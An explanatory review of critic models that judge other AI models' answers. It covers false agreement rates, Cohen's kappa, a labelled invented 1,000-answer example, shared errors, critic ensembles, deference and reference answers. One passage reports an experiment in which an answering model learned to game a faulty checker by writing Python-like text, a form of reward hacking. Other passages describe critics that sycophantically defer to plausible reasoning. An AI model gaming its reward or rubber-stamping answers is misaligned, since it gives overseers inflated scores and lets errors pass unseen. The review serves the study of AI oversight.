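# Training Critic Models with External Knowledge and Retrieval to Reduce False Agreement

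## What a critic model does and how false agreement is measured

A critic model is an AI model that checks the output of another AI model, called the answering model. The critic receives a question and an answer, sometimes with further material, and returns a judgement of the answer. Most critics today are large language models, and the answering models usually are too. Researchers also call critics judges, verifiers, evaluators or reward models, depending on their intended use.

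A critic errs when it rejects a correct answer (a false rejection) or accepts a wrong one (a false agreement). Much recent research aims to reduce false agreement by giving critics outside sources of knowledge, such as documents or a search tool, and training them to use these sources.

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked who sings the theme song of "Half & Half", an American sitcom that ran from 2002 to 2006. The model answered Erica Campbell. Critics that saw only the question and the answer accepted this. A critic that first searched the web found sources naming Melonie Daniels and rejected the answer. The wrong answer names a real singer and reads well, so the critics needed the correct fact to catch the error, and those without search did not have it.

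Those critics relied on parametric knowledge, which is what a model retains from training in the numerical weights (the parameters) that determine its output. This knowledge includes nothing from after training ended, and the critics could not look anything up to fill its gaps.

Retrieval means finding relevant passages in a document collection or on the web and giving them to a model. A search program ranks the passages by how many words they share with the query or how close they are to it in meaning, then returns the top few.

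In retrieval-augmented generation, the system places those passages in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. A critic with search works the same way, except that its output is a judgement and the passages serve as evidence. The critic's weights do not change, so it still has its parametric knowledge, which can conflict with the passages.

### Where critics work, and what their errors cost

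The most familiar use of a critic model is to evaluate other models. A developer runs a model on a few thousand questions, a critic marks the answers, and the share it accepts becomes the model's score. Critics also filter answers. The answering model produces several answers to one question, and the system keeps the one the critic rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the critic's judgement becomes the reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, also describes correction, where the answering model revises its output using the critic's comments.

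Critic models also help people oversee AI systems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that this help is needed because coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's review model reads every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code) and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. Developers can't react to a bug the model missed, so that figure is weak evidence about false agreement.

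False agreement is generally harder to notice than false rejection. If a critic rejects good code, a developer who looks into the complaint will find it unfounded, but nobody has a reason to recheck bad code that the critic accepted. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with language models, draws the same lesson from practice. The checker's false alarms take a human some time to sort out, but an error it misses can pass through the whole procedure undetected. This difference disappears when a critic filters training data, because the right answers it discards go unnoticed just as the wrong answers it keeps do.

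The damage from a checker's errors can build up during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a faultless checker for sums of decimal numbers. In one run, the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format. The answering model stopped using that format and ended up about as good as it was under the faultless checker, but took longer to get there. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true performance fell to almost zero. At moderate rates, random errors, which a model cannot learn to provoke, merely slowed training.

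So the experiment supports the claim that false agreements are worse than false rejections only for false agreements that the answering model can learn to trigger. Whether false agreements are worse in general is still open. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its experiments do not establish that false acceptances are intrinsically more harmful than false rejections.

### Verdicts, preferences, scores and critiques

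The definition of false agreement depends on the form of the judgement. It is simplest for a yes/no verdict, where the critic marks a single answer right or wrong without comparing it to others. The critics in the theme-song case gave this kind of verdict.

In a pairwise preference, a critic picks the better of two answers. If both are wrong, the critic may still pick the better one, but its choice doesn't show that the answer is false. Pairwise preferences therefore work better for judging style and helpfulness than for judging factual accuracy.

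If a critic gives scores, such as 7 out of 10, a pass mark is needed to turn them into verdicts. Raising the pass mark lowers false agreement but raises false rejection, so any claim about the critic's errors holds only for a particular pass mark.

A written critique explains what is wrong with an answer, so the equivalent of false agreement is a fault that the critique omits. In 2024 OpenAI tested such a critic, CriticGPT, on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. Human trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because it raised fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. OpenAI could also adjust how aggressively the system looked for faults, with a more aggressive search missing fewer bugs but inventing more.

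### The error rates and Cohen's kappa

Measuring a critic that gives verdicts takes a set of answers whose correctness is already known, usually from human labels. Four quantities matter most:

- The false agreement rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts.
- The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the critic rejects.
- Precision among accepted answers is the share of accepted answers that are in fact right. It matters most to whoever uses the answers that got through.
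- Cohen's kappa is the critic's agreement with the true labels, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the statistical terms specificity, which is one minus the false agreement rate, and sensitivity, which is one minus the false rejection rate. Many papers call a false agreement a "false positive", but in *Theorist Toolbox* a "positive" is an error found, so a wrong claim that the critic misses is a false negative. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

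The formula for kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement, the share of answers on which the critic's verdict matches the label, and p_e is the agreement expected if the critic accepted the same number of answers at random. If the critic accepts a share *a* of the answers and a share *r* of all answers is right, then p_e = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

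The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 critics, including leading models from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with human preferences. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every critic, and a critic with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48. Raw agreement therefore overstates how well a critic matches human preferences, though chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The paper's raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, and with two evenly split labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

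### An invented example with 1,000 answers

The figures in this example are made up. An answering model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Critic A judges from parametric knowledge alone. It accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Critic B has evidence, and accepts 90% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Critic A (no evidence) | Critic B (with evidence) |
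|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 665 | 630 |
| Right answers rejected | 35 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 180 | 75 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 120 | 225 |
| False agreement rate | 60% | 25% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 10% |
| Precision among accepted | 665 of 845 (78.7%) | 630 of 705 (89.4%) |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | about 0.41 | about 0.65 |

For Critic A, chance agreement is 0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3 = 0.638, so kappa is (0.785 − 0.638)/(1 − 0.638), or about 0.41. The same steps give Critic B a chance agreement of 0.582 and a kappa of about 0.65.

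Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, rises by seven points, the net result of 105 fewer false agreements and 35 more false rejections. Accuracy weights both errors equally, so the total does not show that false rejections doubled. The trade is surely a good one for a medical reference service, but it may not be for someone whose right answers take a lot of work to produce and who checks everything again anyway.

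Accuracy can also reverse the order of the two critics. Suppose the answering model improves until 950 of its 1,000 answers are right, while both critics keep their error rates. Critic A's accuracy is now about 92% and Critic B's about 89%, so Critic A ranks higher even though it lets through 60% of the errors. A critic that accepts every answer would beat both, with 95%. Critic B still has the higher kappa, but only by 0.36 to 0.30, because kappa also depends on the share of right answers.

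This happens with real critics. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge missed 20 violations and the second missed 36, but the second had higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the 917 harmless responses. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It doesn't change with the proportion of right and wrong answers, and in the invented example it is 67.5% for Critic A and 82.5% for Critic B. Balanced accuracy still weighs the two error rates equally, which is again a choice about how much each kind of error matters, and reporting both rates leaves that choice to the reader.

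The errors also distort the answering model's score. With Critic A, the score would be 84.5% when 70% of the answers are right. With Critic B, it would be 70.5%, which is close only because 75 false agreements and 70 false rejections nearly cancel. Lee and colleagues correct the score with an old formula from medical screening. The true share of right answers is the share the critic accepts minus the false agreement rate, divided by one minus the sum of the two error rates. For Critic A, that is (0.845 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60 − 0.05) = 0.70.

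The divisor is the factor by which the critic shrinks real differences between answering models. If one model is truly ten points better than another, Critic A would show a gap of 3.5 points and Critic B a gap of 6.5 points.

The correction needs human labels, including enough on wrong answers, because false agreement can only be measured on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues give the example of a critic that has a false agreement rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and accepts 30% of the answers. For this critic, estimating the true share of right answers with an interval ten percentage points wide takes about 200 labelled answers, split evenly between right and wrong.

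### Rates measured on real critics

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 language models, the newest from the Gemini 2.5 generation, judged feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a false agreement rate above 75%. Their accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%. With that share of invalid feedback, its accuracy works out at about 82%, compared with about 91% for a critic that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback.

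Other measurements are less extreme, and some show critics erring more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model critic that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, although the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of question answering about statutes, the critic was stricter than the human raters. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all cases and wrongly rejected 10.8%, or a false agreement rate of about 3% and a false rejection rate of 15%. The critic rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts because they were too vague.

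*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as critics, found that 60 to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best critics were acceptances of a wrong answer. This figure is a share of the critics' mistakes, whereas a false agreement rate is a share of the wrong answers, so it also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. In the invented example, it is 84% for Critic A and 52% for Critic B.

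A critic's false agreement rate also depends on the model whose answers it judges. Gupta and Joshi report that when one critic without reference answers judged a series of increasingly strong models, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%, so its false agreement rate rose from 32% to 83%. A correction based on the rates from the weaker models would have failed on the stronger ones, whose mistakes were harder to see.

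## Why critics accept wrong answers

A critic may accept a wrong answer because it lacks the fact that would expose the error. It may also share the answering model's mistake and would have given the same wrong answer itself. Or it may adopt the answer's reasoning or interpretation of the question, even though it would have found the error by checking independently.

External knowledge can help with all three causes, but not equally. A document can directly supply a missing fact. It can correct a shared mistake only if the critic trusts the document over its own parametric knowledge, which critics do not always do. Deference is the hardest to fix this way, because a deferential critic accepts the answer without checking it, even when it has a document to check against.

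### Missing knowledge

The theme-song case is about the simplest example of missing knowledge, since one search settled it. But lacking knowledge does not by itself make a critic lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a critic without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of its problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A critic that cannot solve a problem can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, probably depending largely on how convincing the answer looks.

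The knowledge a critic lacks can also be subtler than a name. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a mathematical proof and another criticises each draft. They entered it in FirstProof, a challenge of ten research problems without public solutions, where expert referees graded the proofs. On problem P8, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a technical assertion that the cited papers did not support.

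Schmitt and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 Pro the case again in stages. With the submission alone, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions when they added the human solution, and after they added the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that nobody had proved the central assertion.

The model's change after seeing the human solution fits well with the explanation that it lacked knowledge. It was already looking at the right place, but it judged the gap small until it had a complete argument to compare with. The last step, in which the model read the referees' verdict, is weaker evidence because the model may be repeating that verdict.

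### Mistakes that the critic and the answering model share

If the critic has learned the same misconception as the model that wrote the answer, it finds no discrepancy and confirms the wrong answer, perhaps with high confidence. How often this happens depends on how similar different models' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It compares pairs of models using data from two public leaderboards. One, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. The measure leaves out right answers because two good models will agree on those anyway.

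On HELM, when both models in a pair answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than chance.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In a regression on the HELM data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer in about 13.5 percentage points more of the cases where both were wrong than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about 5 points, sharing a company 6.6 and sharing an architecture 7.6. Choosing a critic from another company therefore helps somewhat, but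 a strong critic and a strong answering model are likely to share many mistakes even then.

The comparison with chance overstates the similarity. Test writers deliberately make some wrong options plausible, so when two models are both wrong, they would pick the same option more than a third of the time even if they had nothing in common. This is still a problem for anyone who uses a critic, because an option that misleads the answering model will mislead the critic too. Errors in the answer key are a more serious objection. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same mistake, and accurate models give the right answer most often. This could explain some of the rise in similarity with accuracy.

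Kim and colleagues also tested how shared mistakes affect grading. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge scored models weaker than itself too high, often most of all those from its own company, and scored stronger models too low. A judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, and weaker models give more wrong answers. A stronger model loses credit on questions it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

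Suppose, for illustration, that the judge errs on half of the questions the answering model gets wrong. If both chose at random among three wrong options, the judge would accept about 17% of the wrong answers. If they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both erred, it would accept 30%. This judge never reads the answering model's reasoning. A critic that does read it might notice a bad step, or might be persuaded by the reasoning.

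Critics can make the same mistakes even when they work in quite different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model critics with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. Two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion, which humans had also rated.

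On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these errors. As a result, sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy only slightly. The best such combination beat the best single critic by 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

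These shared errors were often too harsh. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated conventions among the raters could cause this. So their study is good evidence that critics share errors, but not that they accept answers too readily.

### Why more critics do not remove a common blind spot

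One remedy for an unreliable critic is to use several and reject an answer if any of them flags an error. How well this works depends on how many errors they all miss.

Suppose that a share *b* of the wrong answers contains errors that are invisible to a whole family of critics. Suppose also that each critic catches any other error with probability *d*, independently of the rest. The invisible errors all get through, which contributes *b*. Of the remaining share, 1 − *b*, one critic misses a fraction 1 − *d*, and *m* critics all miss the same error with probability (1 − *d*)^*m*. The false agreement rate of the group is therefore

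*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)^*m*.

With *d* = 0.7, the formula gives these false agreement rates:

| Number of critics | Blind spot *b* = 0.30 | Blind spot *b* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Adding a second and third critic lowers the false agreement rate from 0.51 to 0.32, a larger drop than halving a single critic's blind spot would give. Further critics have almost nothing left to catch, so going from three to ten lowers the rate by less than two percentage points, whereas halving the blind spot of the three would nearly halve the rate.

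Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, proves a more general version. His theorem counts wrong claims as a share of all claims, and it allows for flagged errors that nobody manages to repair. If α is the share of claims that are wrong, *c* the blind spot, δ the probability that at least one critic flags a visible error, and ρ the probability that a flag leads to a repair or a rejection, then the share of claims that are still wrong afterwards is

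α[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − ρδ)].

With independent, equally good critics and ρ = 1, this is the formula above multiplied by α.

Gutiérrez also derives how many critics a given target requires. In the earlier example with 300 wrong answers in 1,000, three critics with *c* = 0.3 and a 70% chance of catching a visible error could bring the number of surviving errors below 100. Adding more critics could never bring it down to 90, because 90 errors lie in the blind spot. Gutiérrez concludes that only something new can reduce *c*, such as new evidence, tools, human expertise, independent training data or formal checks. This is the best theoretical argument for giving critics external knowledge instead of adding more critics.

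The theorem follows directly from its definitions and does not estimate the size of any real group's blind spot. The sharp line between visible and invisible errors is also a simplification. An error that each critic catches 5% of the time counts as visible, but three critics would all miss it 86% of the time.

Adding critics also increases false rejections when a single objection is enough to reject an answer. If three critics each independently reject 10% of right answers, the group rejects 27% of them. Majority voting would cut that to about 3%, but with a blind spot of 0.3 it would raise false agreement from 0.32 to 0.45.

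Measurements on real critics suggest the overlap is large. *SLMJury* formed all ten three-member juries from its five best critics and had them vote. The best jury was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single critic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Documents and search can shrink a blind spot by supplying facts that none of the models learned correctly. They can also create one if every critic in a group reads the same misleading page, because all of them may then make a mistake they would not have made using only what they learned in training.

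### Deference to the answer

Some critics accept wrong answers even when they have the information to reject them. *SLMJury* gave its critics the reference answer, so on mathematics problems they mainly had to compare two results. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, judged 96.0% of GSM-Plus answers correctly when it had to reply with a single word, but only 85.5% when it could reason at length first. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final result. The critic followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion, which *SLMJury* calls reasoning sycophancy. The larger Phi-4's accuracy fell by nearly seven percentage points on the same problems, though longer reasoning improved many critics' accuracy on commonsense questions.

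Debate experiments are also relevant to deference. In a typical debate, models argue about an answer and a judge model decides whether to accept it. Many earlier experiments hid a decisive passage from the judge, so the debaters' quotations supplied missing knowledge, and the benefit of debate shrank when the judge could also read the passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hiding information from the judge, using competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

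A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model reviewed the answer and explained why it agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the comparison condition, the judge read only the proposer's answer and argument.

The proposer's defence made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding the reviewer lowered the judge's false agreement rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five model pairings, with little change in false rejections. Useful reviews gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. In the programming tests, a second model arguing for its own answer did not help as much as the reviewer, so extra text or computing time alone does not explain the improvement.

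Like the judges, the reviewers erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, especially on the grid puzzles. Elasky and colleagues attribute most errors on these puzzles to inheriting the proposer's frame, and most errors on the programming problems to shortcuts. A checker that adopts the proposer's guess at the rule can confirm that the output grid obeys it and still miss that the rule is wrong. To find the error, it has to test the rule against the example grids.

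In the other two pairings, the reviewer made no difference. The judges often stopped checking answers themselves once they had a reviewer's opinion. In the pairing of two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the judge did its own check in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it read only the proposer, but in 16–31% when it also read the reviewer. It treated the review as testimony to summarise. This deference does not depend on who wrote the text, so a judge could also defer to a retrieved document.

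The reviewers in these two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment cannot show whether deference alone would have cancelled the benefit. The experiment also included only five pairings, which is a small sample.

ProofCouncil provides a cleaner but very small comparison. Its critic normally keeps the whole conversation, including earlier drafts and its own past objections. When this critic accepts a proof, the system calls a fresh critic without that history. On problem P10, the critic with history accepted the proof in seven rounds, and the fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees later found that the proof needed major revisions.

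Both critics ran on the same model with the same tools, so a difference in parametric knowledge cannot explain why they disagreed. They probably disagreed because only one of them had the history of earlier objections and replies. Once the author has responded to each of a critic's objections, that critic may treat the proof as finished, even if it has a gap that no objection covered. A fresh critic has to read the argument as it stands. This evidence comes from only one problem, and on P3 the critic was too strict, rejecting at every stage a proof that the referees considered correct up to minor revisions.

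A fresh critic still starts from the same problem statement as the author and may misread it in the same way. In a separate trial on open problems from working mathematicians, the researchers reviewed 21 of ProofCouncil's outputs and found that two solved an easier problem than the mathematician had intended. Schmitt and colleagues say the critic is unlikely to catch such cases because it shares the author's reading. A sentence from the person who posed the problem would help here, but a paper on the relevant mathematics might not.

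### When a model checks its own answers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 accepted fewer of its own answers than might be expected. A model that checks its own answers has the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote them, tends towards the same mistakes and reads its own reasoning, so it might be expected to accept nearly all of them.

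Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tasks in which a short program can check any answer. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed an answer, criticised it in a separate query and tried again until it accepted an answer or reached 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the critic with a sound verifier, a program that always gives the right verdict.

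The first three columns of figures below show the share of 100 problems solved, and the last two show GPT-4's error rates as a critic. The sound verifier's feedback here was only whether an answer was right.

| Task | Single attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier | False agreement | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
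| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected correct answers. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected nearly all the correct answers and replaced them with worse ones. Blocksworld was the only task where it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected correct ones, and the only one where self-critique helped. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement of its own answers, but weak evidence that this judgement is too lenient.

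None of the three causes of false agreement explains this result well. The problem statement contained every fact the critic needed, and GPT-4 did not seem to be deferring to its own answers. It could not check them reliably. In graph colouring, for instance, its critiques mentioned connections that did not exist. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong. A retrieved document would not have fixed such errors, but a tool that does the calculation would have.

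The content of the critique also mattered less than its reliability. GPT-4 solved 42%, 44%, 72% and 14% of the problems on the four tasks when it received the same question up to 25 times, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. These results were better than those with right-or-wrong feedback over 15 rounds. Detailed feedback made a clear difference only in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the result to 87%. Current models are far stronger than this version of GPT-4, so its error rates are not a reliable guide to those of critics today.

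### How general the lean towards acceptance is

*SLMJury* reports that 60–65% of its best critics' errors were false agreements, which looks like good evidence that critics generally lean toward agreeing. Right answers probably outnumbered wrong ones, since the two answering models solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, one of the eight benchmarks. If most of the errors involved the smaller group of wrong answers, the false agreement rate must be well above the false rejection rate.

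But some of these false agreements may be errors in the labels. A program judged whether each response was right by extracting its final answer, and counted the response as wrong when it could not find one. A critic that correctly accepted such a response would appear to have made a false agreement. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, give some reason to suspect this. Six critics from 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they reasoned at length, even though they were shown the correct option. Faulty labels would produce such a common ceiling, and would also help explain why the juries gained so little. *SLMJury* acknowledges that its program may mislabel a small fraction of cases, but does not estimate how many.

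Instructions can also change how readily a critic accepts answers, at least in weaker critics. When prompted to be lenient, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% accuracy because it accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it was prompted to be strict and allowed to reason at length, because it started rejecting right answers. The one-word verdicts of the stronger Qwen3-14B hardly changed.

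After comparing many kinds of checker, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it tests and who built it. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, a language-model critic accepted a third of the wrong answers. A rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of the right answers, an error that typically occurs when a right answer is in an unexpected format. On general science questions, where right answers vary more in form, rule-based checkers recognised only 35–58% of them.

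Unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs, usually err by accepting wrong programs, since they cannot catch a fault that none of those inputs triggers. When researchers expanded the tests of one programming benchmark eighty-fold, models' pass rates dropped by up to 19–29%. But tests that language models wrote for code repairs were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting even the reference solution.

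Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency on a larger scale in *VerifierBench*. They gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and asked them to write programs that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing the state of a system such as a bank's records, and repairing code. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases.

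All 19 models produced verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The verifiers accepted 21.1–70.2% of the valid solutions (a false rejection rate of roughly 30–79%) and rejected 79.2–96.3% of the invalid ones (a false agreement rate of roughly 4–21%). The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, rejected about a third of the valid solutions.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of these false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case and were therefore useless for their task. Many verifiers were broken, and broken programs of this kind tend to reject, so the figures do not mean that a typical verifier was somewhat too strict.

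The models could test their verifiers before submitting them, but the tests often contained the same wrong assumptions as the verifiers. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query. Its own test solution did not use the query either, so the test could not reveal the omission, and the finished verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The verifier and its test solution shared this mistake, but the other solvers did not, so it led to false rejections rather than accepted wrong answers.

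A checker's default verdict may explain much of the difference. A language model usually rejects an answer only if it finds a fault, so it accepts answers whose errors it misses. A program that checks a list of conditions accepts only if all of them hold, so one mistaken condition makes it reject valid work. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but it matters for critics that search. A failed search leads to false agreement if the critic accepts answers unless it finds contrary evidence, and to false rejection if it accepts only what the evidence supports.

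## Giving the critic reference answers, documents and rubrics

The simplest way to give a critic knowledge is to put it in the prompt, next to the question and the answer. The critic doesn't search for anything, because someone has already chosen the material. This material may be a reference answer to grade against, a document, or a rubric, which lists points that a good answer should contain.

### Grading against the critic's own answer

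An early version of this method added no outside knowledge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. It made this error even on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately, so the answers it was shown had misled it.

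Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures from 14 to 6. GPT-4 often still copied the mistake into its own solution because the wrong answers were in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate query and pasted the solution into the grading prompt as a reference answer, which left 3 failures. With so few questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop from 14.

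Having the critic solve the problem in a separate query reduces deference because it commits to a solution before it sees anyone else's. This adds no knowledge, since the solution comes from the same weights as the verdict, and the critic will judge other answers against any mistakes in its own. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

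### Questions the critic cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues also measured how well critics grade answers to questions that the critics get wrong themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a particular accounting standard. Six models answered these questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, whose reference answers the researchers had corrected. Experts marked each of the 1,200 answers three times, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict.

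Five of the models then acted as critics, grading with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between their verdicts on single answers and the experts' verdicts.

| Critic | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Questions it got right: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
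|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

When a critic could not answer a question itself, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance, and a reference it wrote itself did not reliably help. A human-written reference helped every critic a great deal. The left and right halves of the table are hard to compare, because kappa depends on the share of right answers, which is probably lower on the harder questions. The three conditions can be compared within each half, because the critics graded the same answers in all of them.

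The critics also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, especially when they had no reference or used one they had generated. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern. A human reference reduced both false agreement and false rejection, and narrowed the gap between how critics treated their own answers and how they treated other models' answers.

The reference needs to be correct, but a person does not have to write it, and checking a reference usually takes less work than writing one. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the critics' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. When the researchers edited an error into the human references, kappa fell to 0.21, mostly because critics rejected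 correct answers that no longer matched them.

Some human work is still needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a critic is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its verdicts can more than halve the number of true labels an evaluation needs.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from references in *VerifyBench*, using 2,000 answers to reasoning questions. Half the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. Without the reference, most critics' accuracy fell by 5 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

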